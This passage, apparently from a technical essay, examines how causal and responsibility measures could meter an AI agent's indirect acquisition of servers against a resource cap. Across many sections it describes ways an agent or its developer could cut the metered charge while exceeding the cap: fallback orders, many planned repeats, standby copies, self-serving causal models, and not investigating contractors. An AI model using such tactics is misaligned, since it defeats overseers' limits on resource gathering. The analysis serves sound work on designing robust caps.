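Removing the agent's whole policy puts the contractor's 30 units back into the charge, but only because the backup order also came from the agent. Suppose instead that this agent and another company's agent both ask the contractor for the same 30 servers on the same morning, and he rents 30. He would have rented the same 30 if only one of them had asked, so each agent makes a difference of zero. This is *overdetermination*, in which each of two causes is sufficient for the outcome.

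The but-for test fails similarly in cases of *preemption*, where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome if the actual cause had been absent. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers hadn't. In the server version, the other company's order reaches the contractor an hour after the agent's, and he has already rented the 30 servers. The agent's order caused the rental, yet the but-for test assigns it a charge of zero. Both patterns are standard tests for definitions of causation, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds its synthetic evaluation around them.

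A charge of zero can be correct if the cap limits what the agent adds to the world's stock, because an order that only got in ahead of someone else's adds nothing. A zero charge is harder to justify in cases of overdetermination, where the two agents together added 30 servers and neither is charged for any of them. A developer could produce this result by running two copies of an agent, each with its own cap, and having both send every order.

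### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

An *actual cause* is a cause of one particular outcome on one particular run. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, defined it for structural causal models in 2001 and revised the definition in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015, and later work such as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still holds variables at their actual values in the way he proposed. Let *X* be one or more variables with actual values *x*, and let φ be the outcome. With the exogenous variables at their actual values, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

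1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is a set *W* of other variables, and some alternative value *x′*, such that φ fails if one sets *X* to *x′* while holding everything in *W* at the value it actually had.
3. *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

The variables in *W*, held at their actual values, are the *contingency*. If *W* is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single act that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause. The third condition keeps irrelevant parts out of a cause. Halpern remarks that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

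Freezing variables lets the definition handle backups. In the contractor's two-order model, the agent ordered today, so the variable for tomorrow's order is actually 0. If we freeze it at 0 and remove today's order, the contractor receives no order on either day and rents nothing. Today's order is therefore an actual cause of his rental, even though he would have rented the same servers without it.

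Earlier versions of the definition let the contingency include values that never occurred, with an extra condition to limit the wrong results this produces. Halpern describes a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 version, A's loading is a cause of death because it would have been decisive if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version fixes this case but still gives odd results in others. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if there is a third candidate who gets no votes. A resource meter with the same flaw could charge an agent for servers because of events that never happened. The 2015 version avoids both results, and Halpern also shows that it is easier to compute.

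He claims only that one can show a definition to be useful, not that this one is right. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* lists several competing definitions by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens, including one by Beckers in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) proposes another. A specification that relies on actual causation therefore has to name the definition it uses.

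For the two simultaneous orders, let A be 1 if our agent orders and B be 1 if the other company's agent does. The contractor rents 30 if either is 1. Removing our agent's order alone doesn't stop the rental, even if we freeze B, because B's actual value is 1. Only changing both orders stops it, so the pair is the cause and each order is *part of a cause*. Halpern treats the forest fire with two sufficient causes the same way, and notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition.

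A charging rule should count parts, because otherwise both agents are again charged zero. Each agent is then charged 30, for a total of 60, although there are only 30 servers. The charges therefore do not divide the servers between the agents, but each can still be compared with its own agent's cap.

The late order requires more variables, because the equation C = max(A, B) is the same for a late order as for a simultaneous one. Let *F*ₐ be 1 if the contractor fills our agent's order, and let *F*ᵦ be 1 if he fills the other agent's, which he does only if *F*ₐ is 0. The actual values are 1 for *F*ₐ and 0 for *F*ᵦ. Freezing *F*ᵦ at 0 and removing our agent's order leaves the contractor with no servers, so that order is a cause. Removing the late order has no effect, and we can't freeze *F*ₐ at 0 because its actual value is 1. *Causality Without Causal Models* gives the same explanation of why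 Billy's throw is not a cause. The charge is 30 for the early agent and nothing for the late one.

### Counting one unit at a time

The definition applies to events, so metering servers with it takes a step that Halpern does not take. One can ask, for each number *j* from 1 up to what the holder has, whether the agent's act is a cause, or part of a cause, of the event "he holds at least *j* units". The charge is the number of values of *j* for which the answer is yes. When a single act is the whole cause, this comes to

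charge = Y − min Y(without the act, with W frozen)

where *Y* is the number of units actually held and the minimum is over all permitted choices of *W*. If nothing is worth freezing, this is the ordinary difference between 20 and 12 for the recruit. Freezing can only increase it.

The specification should also fix the alternative *x′*. Halpern's second condition allows any alternative value, so if the model includes the option of talking the recruit out of renting anything, the agent is charged 20 merely for not doing so. The figures below use "does nothing" as the alternative.

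All 30 of the contractor's units now count, because he would have had none with tomorrow's order frozen at zero. The charge for the recruit's units depends on how the modeller writes the equations. Let *M* be 1 if the agent persuades him and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be the number of units he holds. The shortest model is S = 12 + 8 × M, which has no variable to freeze. Without persuasion he holds 12 units, so the charge is 8. A longer model separates the units he rents under his private plan, P = 12 × (1 − M), from those he rents for the agent's project, Q = 20 × M, with S = P + Q. Since he dropped the plan, *P* is actually 0. If *P* is frozen at 0 and the persuasion is removed, he holds nothing, so the charge is 20.

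| Act | But-for test, one act removed | Actual cause, no variable for the recruit's plan | Actual cause, with that variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying servers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Launching the successor | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Placing today's order | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Persuading the recruit | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 98 | 128 | 140 |

Both totals for actual causation exceed the cap of 100. With a cap of 130, the agent would pass or fail depending on whether the causal model included a variable for a plan the recruit never carried out.

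### How the choice of variables moves the charge

The recruit's two models agree on everything observable and on what he would have done without the agent. They differ only in whether they include his plan as a variable that can be held fixed. The total of 128 is a mixture because it comes from a model with a variable for tomorrow's order but none for the recruit's plan. A modeller who leaves out both variables, and writes that the contractor rents 30 whether or not the agent orders today, gets 98 again.

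Under the modified definition, adding variables can't reduce the charge for an act that is a cause on its own, provided that the additions leave the existing relations intact, because one can still freeze every variable that one could freeze before. This suggests that a cautious verifier should prefer detailed models, although detail can produce absurd charges. Halpern discusses an engineer who switches a train from the left track to the right one, though the tracks rejoin before the station. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if the model has a single variable for the track, but it becomes one if the model has separate variables for "went on the left" and "went on the right", because one can then freeze "went on the left" at zero.

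Something similar can happen to an agent that only gives advice. A customer has decided to rent 30 servers and asks which of two equally good suppliers to use. The agent recommends the eastern one. If the model has a variable for what each supplier delivers, one can freeze the western supplier's deliveries at zero and change the recommendation to west, and the customer ends up with nothing. The agent's charge is then 30 for answering a question. (This takes the other recommendation as the alternative. If the alternative is silence and the customer would then have picked a supplier himself, the result depends on which one he would have picked.)

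Adding a variable can also remove a charge when an act is only part of a cause. In the example with two simultaneous orders, we can add a variable *F* for "the contractor fills an order from our agent alone". *F* is 1 if our agent orders and the other doesn't. Both ordered, so *F* is actually 0. The contractor now rents 30 servers if either *B* or *F* is 1. Freezing *F* at 0 and removing the other agent's order leaves no servers, so that order is a cause by itself. The pair of orders is then no longer minimal, and our agent's order is not part of any cause. Our agent's charge drops from 30 to zero, although the actual events are the same.

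Halpern gives this construction for the forest fire and defends it. He argues that a modeller who includes only a variable for whether the match alone started the fire cares only about whether the lightning was responsible, and that the definition should reflect that. This seems right for explanations, but it is a serious weakness in a cap, because the agent's developer may have written the model.

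Declaring a variable exogenous can have the same effect. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014), a committed supporter's vote stops being a cause of an election result once the modeller takes the supporter's preference as given. A developer who takes the other company's order as given likewise removes its own agent's order from the causes. So besides looking for missing variables, an auditor would need to ask why each variable was included and why each exogenous one was declared exogenous.

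### Restricting contingencies to normal ones

Halpern also shows that, under the 2005 definition, a verdict can alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" without end as the modeller adds variables that preserve all the existing relations. He shows that this stops if the definition takes account of *normality*. Under suitable assumptions, an additional variable can then turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back.

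Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock account for normality by ranking possible worlds from more to less typical. To show that an act is a cause, one has to change the act, hold the contingency fixed and arrive at a world without the outcome. Under the extended definition, this demonstration counts only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one.

This handles the recruit's case well. The agent can be charged for his first 12 units only by considering a world in which he abandons his private plan although nobody has persuaded him to. That world is less normal than what actually happened, so it can't be used to show that the agent caused those units, and the charge is 8. This also resolves the advice case, because a customer who goes to the western supplier and inexplicably gets nothing is less normal than one who gets his servers.

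Normality is also useful if parts of causes count. Suppose the agent reserves a customer's existing 30 servers in case a rival outbids the customer, and no rival ever bids. The reservation made no difference, but "the agent reserved them and the rival did not bid" satisfies all three conditions, so the reservation is part of a cause of the customer having servers. Halpern has an example with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. He excludes the bodyguard because the world with poison and no antidote is not at least as normal as the actual one. The same argument would reduce the agent's charge for the reservation to zero.

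Charging the agent for the contractor's 30 units also depends on an unusual world, one in which the agent orders on neither day. That world is abnormal by the agent's own standards, because its policy is to order tomorrow if it hasn't ordered today. If "normal" means what the agent typically does, the charge for the contractor returns to zero, and the agent can again avoid a charge by having a backup plan. The 40 units the agent bought for itself might also go uncharged if it habitually buys servers. A specification could, and probably should, stipulate that inaction by the agent is always normal, but the ranking would then be partly a policy decision that somebody has to make before the agent runs.

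### Acts that respond to other acts

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, object that existing definitions neglect the conditions under which agents choose their actions. The process in the title is a standard model of several agents acting over time, each with a limited view of the situation. They give each agent an *information state*, which is the information available to it when it chooses. They base their argument on two stories about poison.

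An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will take each one unless the water is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. The contractor's case has the same structure. Cancelling today's order alone doesn't stop the rental, so the but-for test has to change a set of actions, and the smallest set that works is "ordered today and did not order tomorrow". Not ordering tomorrow therefore counts as part of the reason the contractor has servers.

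Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, because one has to block an order that the agent *would* have placed tomorrow, after finding that it had not ordered today. They propose a requirement, *Counterfactual Eligibility*, under which an action can be part of a cause only if the agent who took it has the same information state in the altered run as in the actual one. Today's order meets this requirement, but tomorrow's inaction does not, because in the altered run the agent would know that no order was in place. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the right answer here, with today's order as the cause and tomorrow's inaction as the contingency.

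It does worse with their other story. A bodyguard puts an antidote into either the victim's water or his wine. The assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote, and the victim dies. Holding the poison fixed in the wine and moving the antidote there from the water would save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as an actual cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

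Suppose two data centres each have room for one large customer, and the agent moves its job from the western one to the eastern one. A stranger who wants 20 servers sees that the west is free and rents them there. If the agent had stayed in the west, he would have rented 20 in the east. But the modified definition can hold his choice of the west fixed while supposing that the agent stayed there, in which case the west is full and he gets no servers. It therefore charges the agent 20 units for servers that the stranger rented for his own purposes and would have had anyway. An agent that moves its jobs often could use up its cap this way without gaining any servers.

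Triantafyllou and colleagues trace the problem to the minimality condition, which covers the cause but not the contingency. The contingency here is the stranger's choice of the west, which explains the outcome by itself, since he would have got nothing in the east. Their second requirement, *Actual Cause-Witness Minimality*, is that the cause and the contingency be minimal together, so that no smaller combination already explains the outcome. The agent's move fails this requirement, and only the stranger's choice remains as a cause.

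Triantafyllou and colleagues considered whether normality could serve the same purpose. It helps with a variant in which the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, and the victim survives. In the data-centre case, the stranger always goes where there is room, so a world in which he and the agent pick the same place is less normal than the actual one. Excluding that world clears the agent, but it also clears the stranger, because the only way to show that his choice mattered is to send him to the full data centre. His 20 servers then have no cause. This might be tolerable for a cap on the agent alone, but Triantafyllou and colleagues are right that it hides the fault in the underlying definition instead of correcting it.

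Triantafyllou and colleagues' repaired definition meets both requirements by construction. It starts from a but-for cause, which may be a set of several actions, and sorts those actions by what each agent knew. Actions whose information state is the same in the altered run belong to the actual cause, and the rest go into the contingency. Contingencies may take values that never occurred, because the definition requires only causes to match what actually happened. In their simulated card games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition violated both requirements often enough to change the agents' shares of responsibility considerably.

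In the worked case, the repaired definition still gives either 128 or 140. The contractor's 30 units count, for the reason already given. The recruit's charge now depends on how many decisions he makes. If dropping his plan and joining the agent's project are two separate actions, then for each of his first 12 units the smallest set that works includes both the agent's message and his dropping of the plan. The message is the cause, the dropped plan is the contingency, and the charge is 20. If he makes a single choice between the plan, the project and nothing, changing that choice alone is sufficient, so the set for each of those 12 units no longer includes the message, and the charge is 8. The repair removes the charge for strangers who react to the agent, but it doesn't specify how finely to divide a person's decisions.

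### What the agent could have prevented

We can also ask who had the power to prevent the 12 disputed units. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects this question to actual causation by turning a structural causal model into a game. Each agent's variable becomes a choice of move, and an agent moves after the agents its variable depends on. Any move other than the one the model's equations prescribe corresponds to an intervention. In the paper's example, a driving assistant brakes for an obstacle while the human driver is distracted. The assistant's braking is a but-for cause of there being no collision, and in the game, not braking is a strategy that leads to a collision.

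Kerkhove and colleagues' general result covers contingencies that consist only of agents' actions. If some actions are an actual cause of an outcome under the modified definition, then the agents who took them and the agents whose actions make up the contingency together have a strategy that avoids the outcome, provided that all other agents behave as the model prescribes. Kerkhove and colleagues also state the converse, but they do not check minimality in their proof. A group that can avoid an outcome may include members who contribute nothing, so such a strategy shows only that the group's actions include a cause.

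A verifier can't use the game to search for causes, because it must already know the contingency for any cause that isn't a but-for cause. Each game also covers only one setting of the exogenous variables, and the models must be free of chance and feedback loops.

Even so, the result shows a real difference between the contractor and the recruit. The contingency for the contractor is tomorrow's order, which the agent controls, so the agent alone could have kept him at zero by ordering on neither day. The contingency for the recruit's first 12 units is the plan he abandoned. Keeping him at zero would have required the agent to stay silent and the recruit to give up that plan anyway. By doing nothing, the agent alone could have prevented 128 of the 140 units, the same figure as removing its whole policy gives.

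This is a better reason for choosing 128 than which variables the modeller happened to include, if the cap limits what the agent adds to the world's stock. If the cap limits what serves the agent's ends, 140 is still the right total. But a charge based on what the agent could have prevented by acting alone fails for the contractor who received two orders on the same morning. Only the two agents together could have prevented that rental, so each is again charged zero.

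## Scaling the charge by degree of responsibility

Suppose again that two agents send the contractor the same order on the same morning, and he rents 30 servers. Each agent's charge is zero under the but-for test and 30 if we count parts of causes. A graded measure of causation allows a charge in between. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines the *degree of responsibility* of an act for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of changes to other variables that makes the outcome depend on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree zero. Here, removing one order makes the outcome depend on the other, so *k* is 1 and each order has a degree of 1/2.

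Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with eleven voters. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one supporter's vote decides the result, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, nobody else has to switch, so each of the six supporters has degree 1. Suppose eleven companies share a data centre and vote on whether to rent 30 more servers, with the agent casting one company's vote in favour. Its vote is at least part of a cause at both 11–0 and 6–5, so a rule that counts parts of causes charges it 30 units each time. Scaling by degree charges it 5 units at 11–0 and 30 at 6–5, where its vote is decisive.

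The scaled charge takes each unit separately, as before, but adds up degrees instead of counting causes:

charge = sum, for j from 1 to Y, of the act's degree of responsibility for "the holder has at least j units"

If every unit has the same degree, this is the size of the holding times the degree. Chockler and Halpern don't multiply degrees by quantities. Doing so assumes that half the responsibility for 30 servers should use up as much of the cap as full responsibility for 15. Each of the two agents is then charged 15 units, and their charges add up to the 30 servers that exist.

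*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. This is some evidence for ranking the 6–5 voter above the 11–0 voter, but not for the exact numbers, which a meter depends on. Chockler and Halpern also quote a principle of American tort law that goes against grading, under which a defendant's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If two people break a $100 bottle together and one of them cannot pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other. A cap based on that principle would charge each agent 30.

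### Whether a frozen variable counts as a change

In the worked case, the agent's 40 units, the successor's 50 and the recruit's extra 8 all depend on the agent's acts without any contingency, so they have degree 1 and contribute 98 units to the charge. The contractor's 30 depend on today's order only if one holds tomorrow's order at zero. Tomorrow's order was in fact zero, so it is unclear whether holding it there counts as a change.

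Chockler and Halpern's formal definition counts only the variables in the contingency whose values differ from their actual ones. There are none here, so the order's degree of responsibility is 1, which makes the charge 30 and the total 128.

A later version counts every variable in the contingency, including those frozen at their actual values. As Triantafyllou and colleagues define it, an agent's degree is the largest value of *m*/*k* over the causes in which it takes part, where *k* is the total number of variables in the cause and the contingency, and *m* is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. Today's order is the cause and tomorrow's is the contingency, so the degree is 1/2. The contractor's units therefore contribute 15, and the total is 98 + 15 = 113. If the model also has a variable for the recruit's private plan, his first 12 units also get a degree of 1/2, which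 makes the total 119, compared with 140 under the original count.

The different definitions of causation don't fully explain the different counts. Chockler's 2016 paper keeps the older definition of a cause but sets *k* to the size of the contingency, which also gives 1/2 for the contractor. *Responsibility and Blame* is itself inconsistent, giving Suzy a degree of 1/2 for shattering the bottle in its introduction but 1 in its worked example, because one can hold Billy's miss at its actual value.

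Chockler and Halpern add that a modeller may reject that contingency as unreasonable, since it has Billy throwing and missing although he never misses. The modeller must then suppose that Billy did not throw, which is a change, so Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. The same applies to the contractor's case if the model has a variable for the agent's plan to reorder. It is just as unreasonable to suppose that the agent has that plan but orders neither today nor tomorrow. Ruling out that contingency requires removing the plan, which is a change, so even the original count gives 15. A specification that refers to "degree of responsibility" without stating the count and the permitted contingencies could therefore mean 113 or 128.

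The count matters more as the agent plans more repeats. Suppose the agent would order on each of the next *n* days if it had not succeeded earlier. Today's order is decisive only if all *n* later orders stay at zero, so the later count gives a total of 98 + 30/(n + 1).

| Planned repeat orders | Degree for the contractor's units | Charge for the contractor | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 128 |
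| 1 | 1/2 | 15 | 113 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 10 | 108 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5 | 103 |
| 14 | 1/15 | 2 | 100 |

With fourteen planned repeats of one order, the agent complies with its cap, even though the four parties still hold 140 units and no repeat order is ever sent. An agent does better still by planning a single repeat of every act. Each of the 128 units then has degree 1/2, for a total charge of 64.

A serious objection to the later count is that it charges an agent less when the agent acquires servers more reliably. Chockler and Halpern recommend the degree of responsibility to engineers as a measure of fault tolerance. If a required event occurs in three states of a system, each state has a degree of 1/3 and the system survives the failure of any two. Designers of reliable systems should therefore avoid components with high degrees. An agent with fourteen planned repeats acquires servers very reliably,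 so the later count reduces its charge.

### Removing the reward for fallback plans

Triantafyllou and colleagues noticed the same problem in the story of the assassin with two chances to poison a victim's water. If he would act only at the first chance, his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would also use the second chance whenever the first had gone unused, his degree falls to 1/2, although he does exactly the same thing and the victim dies in both cases. They propose a family of measures that removes this discount:

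degree = (sum of b × m/k over all causes) ÷ (sum of b over all causes), where k = actions in the cause + actions in the contingency − the agent's own actions in the contingency

In the sums, a cause with two different contingencies, or two different alternative actions, counts as two entries. The user chooses non-negative weights *b* for each agent. The subtraction in *k* stops an agent from reducing its degree by adding its own fallback actions, so the assassin has degree 1 either way. For the contractor, *k* is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the order has degree 1 again, however many repeats the agent planned. The total is then 128.

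The discount was partly a side effect of Counterfactual Eligibility. Under the but-for test, both of the agent's actions are part of the cause, so m/k is 2/2 and the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. Moving tomorrow's inaction into the contingency reduces m/k to 1/2, and the subtraction makes up for this.

It does so only for the agent's own fallbacks. Suppose the developer runs a second copy of the agent that orders tomorrow if the first has not ordered today. Because this fallback belongs to the second copy, it is not subtracted from *k*, and the first copy's charge for the contractor is 15 again. With fourteen copies on standby, the charge is 2. To prevent this, the specification would have to treat the copies as one agent, and so define what counts as a copy.

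The averaging creates another difficulty because it includes causes in which the AI agent has no part. If the model includes the contractor as an agent, his decision to fill the order is also a cause of the rental. With equal weights on each distinct cause, the AI agent's degree of responsibility is the average of 1 and 0, which halves its charge for the contractor to 15. The successor's decision to gather servers similarly reduces 50 to 25, and the recruit's decision reduces 8 to 4. The total becomes 40 + 25 + 15 + 4 = 84, which is within the cap.

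Triantafyllou and colleagues include all causes because the number of causes an agent takes part in is evidence of its power over the outcome. That seems reasonable for comparing members of a team, but under a cap on indirect acquisition it lowers the agent's charge with each intermediary that has a decision to make. The specification can avoid this by giving positive weight only to causes that include one of the agent's own acts, which restores the charge of 128.

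### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in Goofspiel, a card game. In their version, two teams of two play, and every player starts with cards numbered 1 to *N*. In each round, a prize card is drawn from a shuffled deck, the four players each reveal one card simultaneously, and the team with the higher total wins the prize card's value in points. If the totals tie, neither team scores. After *N* rounds, the team with more points wins.

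The two agents under study form one team, and their two opponents are part of the environment. One agent matches the prize whenever it has the card. Its teammate plays its highest card when the prize is large compared with its hand and its lowest card otherwise. Each opponent chooses at random among its cards no higher than the prize when its team is ahead, and among those no lower than the prize when it is not. If it has no cards in that range, it chooses at random from its whole hand.

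For each value of *N* from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents' team failed to win. They searched all the alternative plays for causes of the failure, keeping only those in which cause and contingency together involved at most four actions. Even in a very simple five-card game, where all four players matched the prize every round and drew 0–0, the search found 19 combinations of cause, alternative play and contingency.

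They checked each definition of causation against their two requirements, Counterfactual Eligibility and Actual Cause-Witness Minimality. The table gives results for games in which the two agents take 12 actions between them. The figures for the but-for and modified Halpern–Pearl definitions hold in at least half of those games.

| Definition | Actions wrongly included in causes, out of 12 | Causes not minimal together with their contingency |
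|---|---|---|
| But-for | 3 or more | None |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | 2 or more | 4 or more, where most games had at least 13 causes |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | None | None |

The zeros follow from the definitions. To measure the effect on responsibility, the researchers moved wrongly included actions from the cause to the contingency, or deleted non-minimal causes, and then recalculated both agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method of attribution. The total can exceed 100 per cent because it adds the changes for the two agents.

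These figures are the largest changes in any game, not typical ones. They still matter for a cap because an agent that plans ahead can look for cases where the rule is most wrong. The m/k rule without averaging was the most sensitive to violations of Counterfactual Eligibility, the requirement that decides whether a fallback belongs in the cause. It was the least sensitive to violations of minimality, which changed its results in only one of the 250 games.

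The choice of weights mattered too. In the 0–0 draw, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the researchers counted other factors besides the distinct causes. One reason was that the second agent had three first-round plays that could have improved the result, while its teammate had two. These calculations all assume full knowledge of the players' policies and of the random factors in each game, which nobody has for a real contractor.

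### Degrees are not shares

The charges for two simultaneous orders add up to 30 only because of how that case is built. In the 11–0 election, the eleven voters each have a degree of 1/6, which adds up to about 1.83. In the 6–5 election, the six supporters' degrees add up to 6. If the companies that share the data centre all used agents with caps, the eleven charges for a unanimous vote would add up to 55 units for 30 servers, and the six charges for a 6–5 vote would add up to 180.

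Over-counting also occurs with only two parties. If the agent supplies the money for 30 servers and another company's agent supplies a licence that the rental requires, both have degree 1 and the charges total 60. An auditor therefore can't check the charges by comparing their sum with the number of servers.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". They point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election has the same degree as each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, although one of the hundred might fairly feel less responsible.

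### What the agent knew

The degree of responsibility assumes full knowledge of the causal model and of what actually happened. For an agent that lacks this knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame*, the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks himself as likely as anyone else to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

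Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of ten contractors will rent 30 servers if asked, but doesn't know which. If blame sets the charge, emailing one contractor adds 3 units to the agent's account, and emailing all ten adds 30. But a cap applies to the actual total, not the expected one. Under a cap of 100, an agent with 90 units on its account could email one contractor for an expected total of 93, with a one-in-ten chance of ending at 120. The verifier in the guaranteed-safe approach is supposed to bound the probability of such a breach, and an expected total below 100 doesn't do that.

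Blame also depends on whose beliefs one uses. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his gun is loaded with blanks can have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects, and note that a lawyer might base the doctor's blame on what he should have known. For a cap, the probabilities should come from the world model, because using the agent's own beliefs would lower the charge for an agent that avoided finding out what its contractors do.

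The charge also depends on whether it is set before or after the outcome is known. In another of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a $300 cold from 20 to 30 per cent. Before the outcome is known, the expected cost of spraying is $30. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying made the difference, so the damage is $100. Suppose an agent's message similarly raises the chance that a person rents 30 servers from 20 to 30 per cent, and never discourages anyone from renting. The charge is 3 units if set in advance. If set afterwards, it is 10 units if the person rents and zero otherwise. The later charges average 3 units, so the two methods give about the same total over many messages, but they can differ by 7 units on a single message.

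### Treating the breach as the outcome

One could treat "the four parties hold more than 100 units" as a single outcome and ask what caused it, instead of grading responsibility for every unit. Without the agent's own purchase the total would be 100, which complies, and without the successor it would be 90. Those two acts therefore each have degree 1. Removing the contractor's order on both days together with the persuasion of the recruit leaves 102, so neither act is part of a cause, and the order for 30 servers has degree zero. If the model has a variable for the recruit's plan and one holds it fixed, the same removal leaves 90, and the two acts together become a cause.

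Chockler and Halpern consider a similar case, in which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They want the person with the larger load to have more responsibility, so they replace the degree with the weight of the act divided by the combined weight of the act and its lightest contingency. They give both people an unweighted degree of 1/2, but by their own definition both have degree 1, with or without weights, because removing either load saves the porch. The weights make a difference if the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Either load alone would then break it, and the weighted degrees are 0.9 and 0.1.

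A threshold is the main subject of Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2023), in *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold*. They hold a group responsible for exceeding an acceptable risk if three conditions are met:

1. The probability of the bad event is above the threshold.
2. At the previous step, the group had a strategy that would have kept it at or below the threshold whatever everyone else did.
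3. No smaller part of the group had such a strategy.

In their example, Alice can take a taxi home, with a 1 per cent risk of an accident, or drive drunk, with a 5 per cent risk. The acceptable risk is 2 per cent. She is responsible for exceeding it if she drives, even if she gets home safely, but not if she takes the taxi, even if it crashes. This suits a verifier that approves actions in advance. If the bad event is "holdings exceed 100 units", an agent that places an order with a 5 per cent chance of a breach is responsible for the excess risk whether or not the breach happens.

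Gladyshev and colleagues deal with probabilities, but their definition can be applied to amounts by replacing the risk with the number of units and the threshold with the cap. Suppose that each party can gather at most what it actually gathered, and that the whole period is one step. The agent could have kept the total within 100 by not buying its 40 units. The successor could have done so by gathering nothing. The contractor and the recruit could have done so only together, by giving up 50 units between them. All three groups are responsible, since the definition allows more than one, but it does not assign a number to any of them. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a weakness of groups with several members, a "circle of blame" in which each member can point to another. Here, the contractor and the recruit can each say that the other should have held back.

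Using one step for the whole period matters because Armstrong's objection to the stepwise baseline applies here too. If each day is a step and a successor launched on Monday takes the total over the cap on Wednesday, responsibility depends on who could still have prevented the breach on Tuesday night. An agent that can no longer stop the successor or give up servers by then is not responsible.

In a follow-up paper, *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) argue that when agents are uncertain about their situation, a group is responsible only if it also knows which strategy would prevent the outcome. Knowing that such a strategy exists isn't enough, just as knowing that a safe has a password isn't enough to open it. A cap that used this condition would again favour an agent that doesn't investigate its contractors.

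The same paper adds two kinds of responsibility, one for not choosing the safest option and one for increasing the current risk. A medical system that picks a treatment with a 30 per cent risk of death when one with 10 per cent is available is responsible for not choosing the safest option. Gladyshev and colleagues find that standard too strict for a self-driving car, which could always reduce its risk to zero by parking. It is also too strict for a resource cap, because an agent can nearly always lower the risk of a breach by doing less.

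Applying a threshold still requires deciding whose holdings count toward the total. Here the total covers four parties because the worked case lists four. Without the successor, the total would be 90 and there would be no breach.

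## Dividing the charge among all contributors

When 30 servers require one agent's money and a licence from another company's agent, the counterfactual rule charges each agent 30, just as degrees of responsibility do. The worked case has the same double counting. Without the agent, the four parties would hold 12 units instead of 140, a difference of 128. Removing only the successor would lower the total by 50, removing only the contractor by 30, and removing only the recruit by 20. If all four parties had caps, their charges would total 228 units for 140 servers.

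Double counting does not affect a single cap, since the agent's charge of 128 does not depend on what anyone else is charged. It matters when a regulator uses several caps to limit a total. To keep ten agents from gathering more than 1,000 servers between them, the regulator might cap each at 100. If the agents often work together, they will reach their caps long before the total reaches 1,000, because the same servers are charged to more than one agent. Charges that add up to the number of servers would avoid this.

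### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting jointly, has a standard way to divide a total among the people who produced it. It starts with a function *v* that gives the number of units each group would gather if only its members acted. The *Shapley value*, named after Lloyd Shapley, supposes that the contributors join one at a time. It credits each with the units that its arrival adds, then averages over all orders of joining. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use it to divide blame for a team's poor performance. For *n* contributors, the formula is

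share of i = sum, over all groups S without i, of w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!

Here |S| is the size of the group, and the weight w(S) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. With four contributors, the weight is 1/4 when nobody or everybody else has already joined, and 1/12 for each group of one or two.

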